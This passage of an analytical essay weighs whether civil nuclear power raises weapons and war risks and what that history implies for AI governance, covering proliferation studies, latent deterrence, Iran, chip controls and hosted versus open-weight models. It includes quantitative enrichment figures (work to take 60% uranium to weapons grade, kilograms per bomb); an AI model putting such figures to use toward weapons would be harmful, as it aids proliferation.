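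Miller did not control for cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance, nuclear skills or treaty membership, because an energy programme might raise the weapons risk through any of them, and controlling for them could hide that effect. This made his test more likely to find the effect that critics of nuclear power expect, so his failure to find one carries more weight. He later added treaty membership and nuclear skills as a check, and the results hardly changed.

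His decision to control for industrial capacity is debatable, because industrial capacity depends partly on electricity production, and reactors produce electricity. A country that builds several large reactors could cross the threshold for industrial capacity because of them, so controlling for it would hide some of the reactors' effect. Controlling for industrial capacity and wealth cut the multiplier from 2.7 to 1.4. Most countries with reactors probably had steelworks and large power stations before their first reactor, so the lower figure is likely to be nearer the truth.

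Fuhrmann had to leave membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty out of his models of weapons acquisition because no country had ever acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to it, and his method cannot estimate the effect of a factor that perfectly predicts the outcome. The treaty may be part of the reason for that record, but a government determined to have a bomb can also stay outside it, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, or try to leave first, as North Korea did.

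### Countries that never got reactors, and countries that stopped short

If suppliers refuse to sell reactors to the governments they trust least, reactors will look safer in the data than they are. Miller found that foreign governments tried to block power reactors in Libya and Iran, and succeeded only in Libya. He thinks such cases are too rare to affect his results, but with only fifteen weapons programmes in the data, two or three would affect them a good deal. He also found that countries with energy programmes were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally, which gives them less need for a bomb of their own. Some of his models control for such alliances, but a yes-or-no measure doesn't show how much a government trusts its ally.

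All these studies describe a world with safeguards, export controls and American pressure. A link between civil programmes and weapons that persists under safeguards might have been much stronger without them, so Fuhrmann's results do not establish his conclusion that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot separate peaceful from military uses. Miller's results do not make safeguards unnecessary either, and he recommends keeping or strengthening them.

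The studies also count only countries that pursued or acquired a bomb, so they leave out those that built the means to make one and stopped there. Miller cites data collected by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach on 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. Fifteen of them had energy programmes. He accepts that having this capability may be a weak form of proliferation, but considers it much better than having an arsenal. He credits intelligence and the threat of sanctions with keeping several of these countries from going further. If he is right, their restraint depends on this pressure, and they would still have the plants and skills if it weakened.

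## Does civil nuclear technology change the chance of war or of nuclear use?

The studies of pursuit and acquisition do not cover the last step, from having a nuclear weapon to using one. The only use in war was in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nine years before any power reactor supplied electricity to a grid. Nobody can therefore compare how often states with and without civil nuclear power use nuclear weapons.

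By a rough count, nuclear-armed states have since accumulated about 540 country-years without using a nuclear weapon. The state had a working power reactor in about 410 of these and none in the other 130, which are mostly from Israel, North Korea, and China before 1991. These records are consistent with a yearly chance of use per state of up to 0.9% with reactors and up to 2.8% without. Even 0.9% would be alarming, since with nine armed states it would mean roughly an 8% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere each year. The record is too short to rule out a risk that high, let alone to detect an effect of reactors.

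Acquisition is still evidence about use, but doubling the chance of acquisition doubles the chance of use only if new owners are as likely as others to use their weapons. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart, while Russia seems to have come fairly close to using a nuclear weapon. A January 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment dismisses most of the 135 "nuclear threats" that the media counted between February 2022 and the end of 2024, but finds evidence that in the early autumn of 2022 Russian commanders were preparing for a possible nuclear detonation to stop Ukrainian advances. Civil nuclear power had no obvious part in this, because Russia had been armed since 1949 and the preparations were a response to losses on the battlefield.

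A government is most likely to use a nuclear weapon in a war that is going badly, so civil technology could also change the risk of nuclear use by making wars more or less common. Researchers have studied this mainly through nuclear latency, which they usually measure by whether a state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

### Does latency keep attackers away?

In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had no bomb, but it had reactors and a small reprocessing plant. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of a book by Fuhrmann, uses the case to introduce three ways a state without nuclear weapons might deter an attack. It can threaten to respond by building a bomb, which most other governments would dislike. It can threaten to build one during the war and use it. Or it can come so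 close to having a bomb that an attacker can't be sure it doesn't already have one.

All three threats are weaker deterrents than an actual arsenal. The punishment would come late, which gives the attacker time to prevent it, and carrying it out would hurt the state that made the threat. Preparing to carry it out may also provoke the attack that the threat was meant to prevent. In 1991 the American commander in the Gulf, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device, but the coalition still launched its ground war in February. Iraq had in fact begun a crash programme and hoped to have a weapon by April.

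In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) listed 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants built in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. They then examined every pair of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, treating each country in turn as the possible attacker and the possible target. A target with at least one working plant and no nuclear weapons was nearly 40% less likely to face a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. This result held when they allowed for whether the target had a weapons programme. Countries with such plants also appeared 77% more likely to start disputes, but that link disappeared once they allowed for weapons programmes.

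They rightly describe their findings as "far from definitive". They count a laboratory that separates a few grams of plutonium the same as an industrial enrichment plant. Their latent states also include the Netherlands, which has few enemies and belongs to a nuclear-armed alliance. If countries like this account for much of the 40%, the findings attribute peace to the plants that has other causes.

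In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They used a different design and counted only violent disputes. Latent states were no less likely to be the target of one, and were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Both results can be true if latency discourages threats and shows of force but not violence. Alternatively, violent disputes may be too rare for a real deterrent effect to show up in the data.

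Fuhrmann later argued that the effect depends on what a state seems to want. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he used an enlarged list of plants, covering 33 countries, and divided nuclear programmes into restrained and unrestrained. A programme is unrestrained if leaders have decided to build a bomb, the project is a national priority with broad support at home, and nobody intends to abandon it. In one test, he measured how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He compared the change in voting after one rival gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. When the programme was restrained, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12% more alike over at least the next six years, but when it was unrestrained, they moved 10 to 32% further apart.

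Votes at the United Nations are only distantly related to war, but Fuhrmann reports a similar pattern in other outcomes. States with a plant and a restrained programme had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States with a plant and an unrestrained programme deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack. This could explain why the earlier studies disagreed, since each averaged over two groups that may behave in opposite ways.

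The weak point in Fuhrmann's argument is how it defines "restrained". Fuhrmann classifies programmes by what leaders had decided, which historians can often establish from documents decades later, but a rival has to guess at the time. If the rival guesses wrong, a state can suffer the consequences of an unrestrained programme even though its own is restrained.

Scholars also disagree about how close to a bomb a state must be to benefit most. Tristan Volpe (Carnegie Endowment, 2017) argues that leverage is greatest at a middle level of latency, because a state with too little capability can't credibly threaten to build a bomb and one with too much can't convincingly promise to stop. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, replies that being closer is better for deterrence, provided that the state can reassure others. *The Nuclear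 Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) argues that states have most often gone on to build weapons from a medium level of fuel-cycle development, and that states which mastered the whole cycle without building a bomb rarely built one later. If this is right, the level at which Volpe expects a state to have the most leverage is also the one at which its neighbours have the most reason for alarm.

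Almost all of this evidence concerns enrichment and reprocessing, with much less on peaceful programmes in general. Michael Horowitz asked in a 2013 book chapter whether nuclear power and militarised conflict are linked. A review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, reports the finding that countries with weapons programmes are more likely to start conflicts, while countries with peaceful programmes are much less likely to. This is weak evidence that reactors make a country less warlike, because governments that avoid wars may also be the ones that keep their nuclear programmes peaceful. It does count against the idea that reactors make a country more warlike.

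Studies of how nuclear weapons affect conflict between states have produced mixed results, as Atwell and Logan (2026) note in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*. It would be surprising if the mere ability to build weapons, known as latency, had a clearer effect. On present evidence, latency may modestly reduce minor disputes for states that nobody suspects of wanting a bomb. It does not dependably protect a state from a serious attack, and it can help cause one if the state is under suspicion.

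### Why attackers bomb civil sites

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had other causes. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel made two surprise attacks in peacetime, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Other attacks nearly happened. In the 1980s, for example, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the strike could well have led to war.

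Some of the targets were civil. France had supplied Iraq's Osirak research reactor for peaceful purposes only, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Iran bombed it in September 1980, a few days after Iraq invaded, and did little damage. Israel destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about "another Holocaust". The IAEA's director-general, Sigvard Eklund, said the raid was also an attack on safeguards. From 1984 onwards, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr. Those raids were part of a campaign against economic targets, so they are poor evidence that power reactors provoke preventive strikes.

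Inspectors could not settle Israel's doubts about Osirak, because a safeguards report describes what a state has done with its material so far, and Israel feared what Iraq would do later. A simple rule explains why a rival may attack even if it thinks a programme is probably peaceful. A strike is worthwhile if

chance of a bomb × chance the strike prevents it × harm from the bomb > cost of the strike

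Suppose a government expects a rival's bomb to do it 1,000 units of harm and a strike on the rival's nuclear programme to do it 50, and thinks a strike has a 50% chance of working. It will attack if it believes there is more than a 10% chance that the rival will build a bomb. To avoid an attack, the rival would have to convince this hostile government that the programme is at least 90% likely to stay peaceful. If the rival spreads its work over many sites and the strike's chance of success falls to 20%, the threshold for attacking rises to 25%.

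Whether a state attacks another's nuclear programme depends mostly on how much harm it expects from the programme, and states can expect different amounts of harm from the same one. In a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they had a history of violent conflict with its owner and when the owner was highly authoritarian. Every non-nuclear state that suffered such an attack was undemocratic, although several democracies also sought the bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Many practical considerations, such as a raid's chance of success or its likely downsides for the attacker, were not statistically significant, but this may be only because there were so few attacks.

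A reactor that would be harmless in one country can lead to war in another. If a state has a bitter enemy, civil nuclear technology can raise the chance of conventional war even if the government never considers building a bomb. The effect on the chance of nuclear use is less clear. A successful strike on a nuclear facility may delay a weapon by years, but it may also persuade the government that was attacked that it needs one. Many people think this happened in Iraq, which began a secret effort to enrich uranium after losing its Osirak reactor.

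### Iran

Iran began its nuclear programme under Atoms for Peace. It signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 1957, received an American research reactor in the 1960s and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The Shah planned more than twenty power reactors, and a West German firm started building the first at Bushehr in 1975. The 1979 revolution stopped the work. Russia took over the project in the 1990s, and the reactor began supplying electricity in 2011.

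Iran's Bushehr reactor uses Russian fuel, so it gave Iran no pressing need to enrich uranium. Iran secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz anyway, and later a second inside a mountain at Fordow. In 2007 American intelligence concluded with "high confidence" that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003 but was still enriching. Some Iranian officials thought it best to keep enriching without building a weapon. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbours would see that attacking it was "foolhardy".

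Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted closer inspection and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kg of it, in return for sanctions relief. Mehta and Whitlark argued that critics of the deal need not fear the capability it left in place, because this latent capability was more likely to harm Iran than to give it influence. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment and reached 60% in 2021.

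No power reactor needs uranium enriched to 60%, and the separative work formula shows why Iran's stock of it caused alarm. Enriching it to 90%, with 20% left in the waste, takes only about 2.2 units of work per kilogram of product, because almost 99% of the work is already done. The plant described earlier would need about four days to make one bomb's worth from this material, compared with a year from natural uranium. Each bomb would use 44 kg of the 60% material, and Iran had more than 400 kg, enough for about nine bombs.

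Fuhrmann wrote in April 2025 that Iran had the technology but not the reputation needed for latent deterrence, because some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. On 22 June American bombers struck Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

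The attack is the clearest failure of latent deterrence so far. Rafsanjani's threat depended on Iran being able to build a bomb after an attack, and the attackers evidently thought they could prevent this or live with the risk. Perhaps Iran's latency had deterred them for some of the 23 years since Natanz came to light, but fear of a wider war would explain the delay equally well. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants and left the working reactor at Bushehr alone. Attackers have good reason to avoid a running reactor, since hitting it could spread radioactive material across the Gulf. But for years neither government had treated Bushehr as the main danger, because Russia supplied its fuel and took the used fuel back.

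Inspectors had still not traced Iran's 60% enriched uranium when American and Israeli forces attacked the country again on 28 February 2026, beginning a much wider war. The strikes had opposing effects on the risk of an Iranian bomb. The loss of centrifuges and scientists makes an attempt to build one less likely to succeed, but the missing uranium, which is close to weapons grade, makes success more likely. Having been attacked twice also gives the government a stronger motive to try. Nobody outside Iran can measure these effects well enough to tell whether the overall risk rose or fell.

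Even after Iran's experience, Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to make the strategy work. All three can make fissile material, and hardly anyone thinks they are rushing to build a bomb. They are also American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell whether their enrichment plants helped deter an attack.

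### Weapons uranium as reactor fuel

Eisenhower's hope that peaceful use would draw material away from bombs came true on a large scale forty years after his speech. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had far more warheads than it wanted and little money to guard them. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States buy the uranium in them. Under a 1993 agreement known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia took 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons stocks, diluted it and sold it as fuel for American power stations. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. For much of those two decades, the fuel generated about a tenth of America's electricity.

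Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kg each, by mixing it with uranium enriched to about 1.5%. This produced roughly 15,000 tonnes of fuel. If Russia had kept the fuel, it could have enriched it again to remake the 500 tonnes with about 30 million units of enrichment work, little more than a year's output from its plants. But American reactors burned the fuel, so Russia would have to start from natural uranium. Other governments would notice, because that would take about 96 million units, more than three years' output, and 109,000 tonnes of uranium, roughly what all the world's mines produce in two years.

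The agreement therefore made much of Russia's disarmament slow and expensive to reverse. The case that it made Russia less likely to use a nuclear weapon is weaker. Moscow had already decided to retire most of the warheads, and it kept several thousand others, along with hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A government needs only a few warheads to stop an advancing army. The programme had ended nine years before Russian commanders made their preparations in 2022, and it had not left them short of weapons.

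The stronger argument that Russia's uranium sales lowered the chance of nuclear use is that they turned material that could have been stolen into reactor fuel. In the 1990s Russian nuclear sites had poor security and unpaid staff, and highly enriched uranium is the material from which a terrorist group could most easily make a crude bomb. The sales also earned Russia's nuclear ministry about $17 billion, which gave its workers a reason to stay and its managers a reason to look after the uranium. However, the same ministry made Russia's warheads, so some of the money may have helped maintain the remaining arsenal. The sales probably reduced the risk of nuclear terrorism, but the size of the reduction is unknown because nobody can know how many thefts would have happened without them.

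The bargain depended on power reactors, since the uranium would have had almost no other buyers. Plutonium was harder to sell because reactor fuel made from it costs more to produce than ordinary uranium fuel. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mostly by turning it into reactor fuel, but this needed a subsidy. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 as relations worsened, and the United States abandoned its unfinished fuel plant in 2018 after spending billions of dollars on it.

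## Which parts of the nuclear argument apply to AI?

A civil nuclear programme makes it easier for a state to build a bomb, but it also gives other governments ways to restrain that state, so the two effects can offset each other. If AI makes weapons easier to build without giving governments similar ways to restrain those who might build them, its spread could raise the weapons risk even if the spread of reactors did not.

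AI can contribute to more kinds of weapon than a reactor can. A general-purpose AI model might help a government plan a war, a criminal break into computers, or a small group make a chemical or biological weapon. In the last case, the model's help resembles the training Indian scientists received at Oak Ridge more than the plutonium they later separated, because it provides knowledge, and somebody must still supply the materials and do the work.

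| What restrains misuse | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | Every bomb needs kilograms of fissile material | Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, but copying it takes none |
| A visible step from civil to weapons use | Enriching uranium beyond fuel grade, or separating plutonium | Often just a different request to the same model |
| Few suppliers | Firms from five countries build most new reactors | Very few firms make the best chips, but many publish models |
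| Dependence on continued supply | Reactors need fresh fuel | Hosted models need the provider's computers, open-weight models do not |
| Users that governments can identify and threaten | States | States, companies and individuals |

### Advanced chips and fissile material

The most promising similarity is that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both require physical inputs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that a bomb requires centrifuges or a reprocessing plant, and a leading AI model requires advanced chips. Few organisations have enough of these chips, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power.

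In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no input as "excludable" as plutonium or enriched uranium, meaning none that suppliers can withhold as reliably. They concede that the chip industry is very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of existing chips.

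Smuggling is the weakest of these points, since governments still find it worthwhile to control centrifuges even though A. Q. Khan's network smuggled them. A bigger difference is that a state needs another 25 kg of uranium for each additional bomb, whereas a company that has trained a model can copy it for almost nothing.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) favour controls on chips but acknowledge that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, has no obvious nuclear parallel. A published bomb design has often not been enough to give a state a bomb, because the state must still make the fissile material. Published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip training, the most expensive step, and running a model takes much less computing power. Chips are also harder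 than uranium to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

Chip controls can therefore considerably slow someone who wants to train a leading model, but they do much less to stop someone from misusing an existing one. Even the first effect fades over time, since Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to let people with fewer chips reach any given capability, so that controls mostly delay them.

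An AI model cannot supply highly enriched uranium, so a group that uses one to help build a nuclear bomb still faces the main obstacle, which is obtaining fissile material. A biological weapon has no ingredient that is as hard to make, because a pathogen reproduces. Controls on materials therefore protect best against nuclear weapons, and AI's help with knowledge probably matters more for biological ones.

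Horowitz and Kahn compare this sort of help to having more people with physics doctorates, which also makes it easier for countries to acquire weapons of mass destruction. They observe that governments do not regulate advanced degrees the way they regulate weapons. The comparison is useful because trained people were one of Holdren's reasons for worrying about civil nuclear power. But a doctorate takes years and trains one person, while a single model can answer millions of people at once. When Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025, they also thought it uncertain whether AI's help to unskilled attackers was real or only hypothetical.

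### The line between civil and weapons work

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI lacks the "hard lines" between peaceful and military use that make the spread of nuclear weapons much easier to prevent. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to prevent either step. A harmful AI system has no separate capability or "mode" that distinguishes it from a harmless one. A model that helps chemists make new drugs might help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes marketing emails can also write disinformation.

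The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less sharp than the claim that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose implies. France reprocesses used fuel for its power industry, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. An enrichment plant's buildings and machines also don't reveal whether a state intends to make reactor fuel or a bomb.

The nuclear material itself is much easier to interpret. An inspector can take a sample and measure its enrichment, which is how the world knew that Iran had enriched uranium to 60%. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that monitoring arms agreements generally relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their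 methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts in the field would accept.

Some nuclear inspection methods may still work for AI. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests that inspectors could track specialised chips much as they track uranium, but he finds no nuclear precedent for checking how people use software. An inspector who has counted every chip in a building can work out how large a model its owner could train, but not what people later use the model for.

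*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and claims that restricting military AI while permitting civil AI is "structurally impossible" because the technologies are identical. This exaggerates the difficulty. A program that guides missiles differs from a customer-service chatbot in its training data, its hardware and its owner. A company can also instruct one general model to answer questions about medicines and refuse questions about nerve agents, although the model will make mistakes.

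### Hard to tell apart, and used everywhere

Almost every technology has both civil and military uses, so calling AI "dual-use" is little help in predicting whether anyone can control it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe instead ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civil ones, and how widely armed forces and the civil economy use it.

If military and civil uses of a technology look alike, inspectors must look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Governments can usually find a way around one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when governments face both, a combination they call the "dead zone".

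A 2023 study tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them. Some of its examples fit into a grid.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons |

States have agreed to limits on the examples in every box except the bottom right, where they have almost always failed to agree on any. The main exception is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the bottom-right box, and they restate the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

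On this view, governments accepted close nuclear inspection because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy, and inspections never depended on a clear line between civil and military plants. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not that they would learn about anything else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes instead that civil and military nuclear work are separable, because it looks at enrichment levels. The two views are compatible, because a uranium sample can show that a state has enriched beyond civil levels, but a plant running at fuel grade is little evidence of whether the state intends to do so.

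Large AI data centres are fairly easy to find. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a large cluster of chips as a visible industrial installation that needs a great deal of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and military programmes. To learn whether its owner has broken a rule, a monitor might need to see which chips are running and what they are computing, and so might learn how a leading laboratory works. Monitors might also discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model, when they can no longer prevent its spread.

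Vaynman and Volpe wanted to explain arms control agreements, not to find out whether civil use leads to weapons. Their theory is relevant to the no-effect claim because much of the restraint on nuclear weapons comes from inspection. If governments can't inspect AI in a comparable way, less will offset whatever help AI gives to weapon-makers. Their evidence is only suggestive, since it covers just 24 technologies and political disputes also cause agreements to fail.

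A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the United States wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The two could now be told apart by satellite, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed their first limits on long-range missiles.

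Vaynman and Volpe want to bring about a similar change in AI deliberately. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members would give military systems distinct hardware, safety protocols or technical markers. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. This could help governments monitor one another's armed forces, but it would do little about a person who uses an ordinary civilian model to make a weapon, because no military system would be involved.

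### Chemicals and biotechnology

Chemistry shows that a technology can be used throughout the civil economy and still be open to inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons, inspectors visit private factories, although companies won limits on what the inspectors may see. Inspection was possible because chemical weapons had only a small role in most armed forces, so inspections revealed few other military secrets, and because inspectors could look for particular substances.

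Biotechnology is harder to inspect than chemistry. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a standing system of inspection, partly because of this overlap and partly because governments disagreed about trade secrets, export controls and their own defensive research. AI looks more like biotechnology than chemistry, since a model contains no banned substance for an inspector to find.

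Both fields also provide some evidence about users that are not states. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had used front companies to buy ingredients through ordinary trade, and no supplier had the leverage over the sect that the United States had over Taiwan. But Aum's attempts at biological weapons failed, although it had money, equipment and trained scientists. Civil technology gave the sect the means to try and a cover for its purchases, but the biological work seems to have failed for lack of skill, which a capable AI model might supply.

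### No single day of acquisition

Having even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn call AI's strategic value continuous. Like engines or electricity, it gives an advantage that depends on how well it performs and how widely a country uses it. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) similarly calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments could count and cap. It sees the contest over AI as a competition for chips, factories and talented people.

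The nuclear studies could count the countries that started weapons programmes and the countries that got the bomb. A similar study of AI would have nothing equivalent to count, because nobody acquires AI on a particular day. Researchers instead have to measure uplift, which is how much a given model helps a given kind of person with a given task. The *AISE Markers Series* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, adds that "AI" covers systems as different as optimisation algorithms that have worked reliably for decades and language models whose outputs vary. An answer for one kind of system may therefore be wrong for another.

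But a technology that improves gradually can still change the risk suddenly. Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps and that unskilled people always fail at the seventh. Models could get better at helping with the other nine for years without changing the risk, and then a small improvement at the seventh could raise it a great deal. So a national economy may benefit from each improvement, while a would-be poisoner may gain little until models can help with the step that stops him. Horowitz and Kahn allow for one sudden change, a "superintelligence" that gives its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

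### Companies that supply, individuals that use

Seventeen countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, whereas ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within months of its release in 2022. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would let one nuclear power safely disarm another. He is more worried that it would enable individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

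The restraints that Miller describes work on governments. Taiwan's officials gave in in 1977 because their country needed American reactor fuel and protection. An individual has no power grid or alliance to lose. Prison is a serious threat to most people, but not to somebody who expects to die in an attack or doesn't expect to be identified.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in who supplies it and who controls its release. Klyman and Piliero cite figures showing that companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. Private firms also build reactors, but they need their governments' permission to export them, whereas AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to publish. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as powerful actors whose choices about whether and how to release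 a model can directly affect risk.

Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime an "export cartel" and note that a cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, restricting the best ones will achieve little. The United States had the same problem on a smaller scale when France took over American fuel deliveries to India.

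### Learning from a poor match

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison still has value despite these many differences. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike.

Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. Under this proposal, rivals hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Other writers look for mistakes to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord found that spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, and concluded that an AI laboratory should not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work. Still others point out that serious people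 once proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. Hatz adds that if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, that is also useful to know.

She is right about that, but her reply does not answer every critic. Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to copying nuclear institutions, and a person can agree with them and still learn from the contrast. She also included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so her sample was unlikely to include people who thought the comparison useless. This makes the 43 works poor evidence of how often the analogy leads scholars to sound advice, though they are good evidence of how scholars use it.

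Critics of the analogy sometimes simplify nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and some scholars in Hatz's review think the bombings produced an agreement about danger that AI lacks. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls this story too simple. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, by which time four more countries had tested the bomb. So the lack of an AI catastrophe is weaker evidence against future agreement than it first appears.

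### Hosted models and reactor fuel

The nuclear argument about supply seems most useful for comparing hosted and open-weight models. The comparison below is an inference from how the two kinds of supply work, not a finding from the literature on either.

A country that imports reactor fuel must keep going back to its supplier, who can look for signs of a weapons programme and stop deliveries. Similarly, the user of a hosted model must send every request to the provider, who can read it, refuse it, close the account and tell the police. Hosting therefore provides versions of both of Miller's restraints, which are a greater chance of discovery and the threat of being cut off. The user of an open-weight model is more like a country that mines and enriches its own uranium. Neither restraint applies, because the developer cannot see what people do with the model and cannot take it back.

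In the invented figures below, 1,000 people try to make a weapon. Each has a 2% chance of success without a model and a 3% chance with its full help.

| Invented case | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| No model | 20 |
| Hosted model, no checks | 30 |
| Hosted model, provider refuses 80% of these users | 22 |
| The same, and police stop one in eight of those refused | 20 |
| Provider refuses 80%, who turn to an open-weight model with half the uplift | 26 |
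| Open-weight model with the full uplift | 30 |

In the fourth row the effects cancel. The 200 people who get past the provider carry out two more attacks than they would have without the model, and the arrest of 100 others prevents two. If the police stopped more than one in eight, people would be safer with the hosted model than with no model. The fifth row shows how much this depends on other suppliers, because refusing a request removes only the help that the hosted model offers beyond the best freely available model.

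Supplying AI differs from supplying reactor fuel in several ways. Most basically, fuel suppliers could change what a government wanted to do because losing the fuel would have hurt the whole country, whereas losing an AI account does the user little harm. An AI provider restrains people mainly by refusing to help them, sometimes by exposing them, and seldom by deterring them. If attackers learn that the provider is watching, the careful ones will avoid the model. They will get no help from it, but the provider will have no chance to expose them.

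Providers must also find a few dangerous users among many harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a model's 100 million users want to make a weapon, and the provider's system detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging one in every thousand of the rest. It would flag 800 people who want to make a weapon and about 100,000 who don't, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be a real threat. Nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies watch only a few dozen countries with power reactors, and can study each of them for years.

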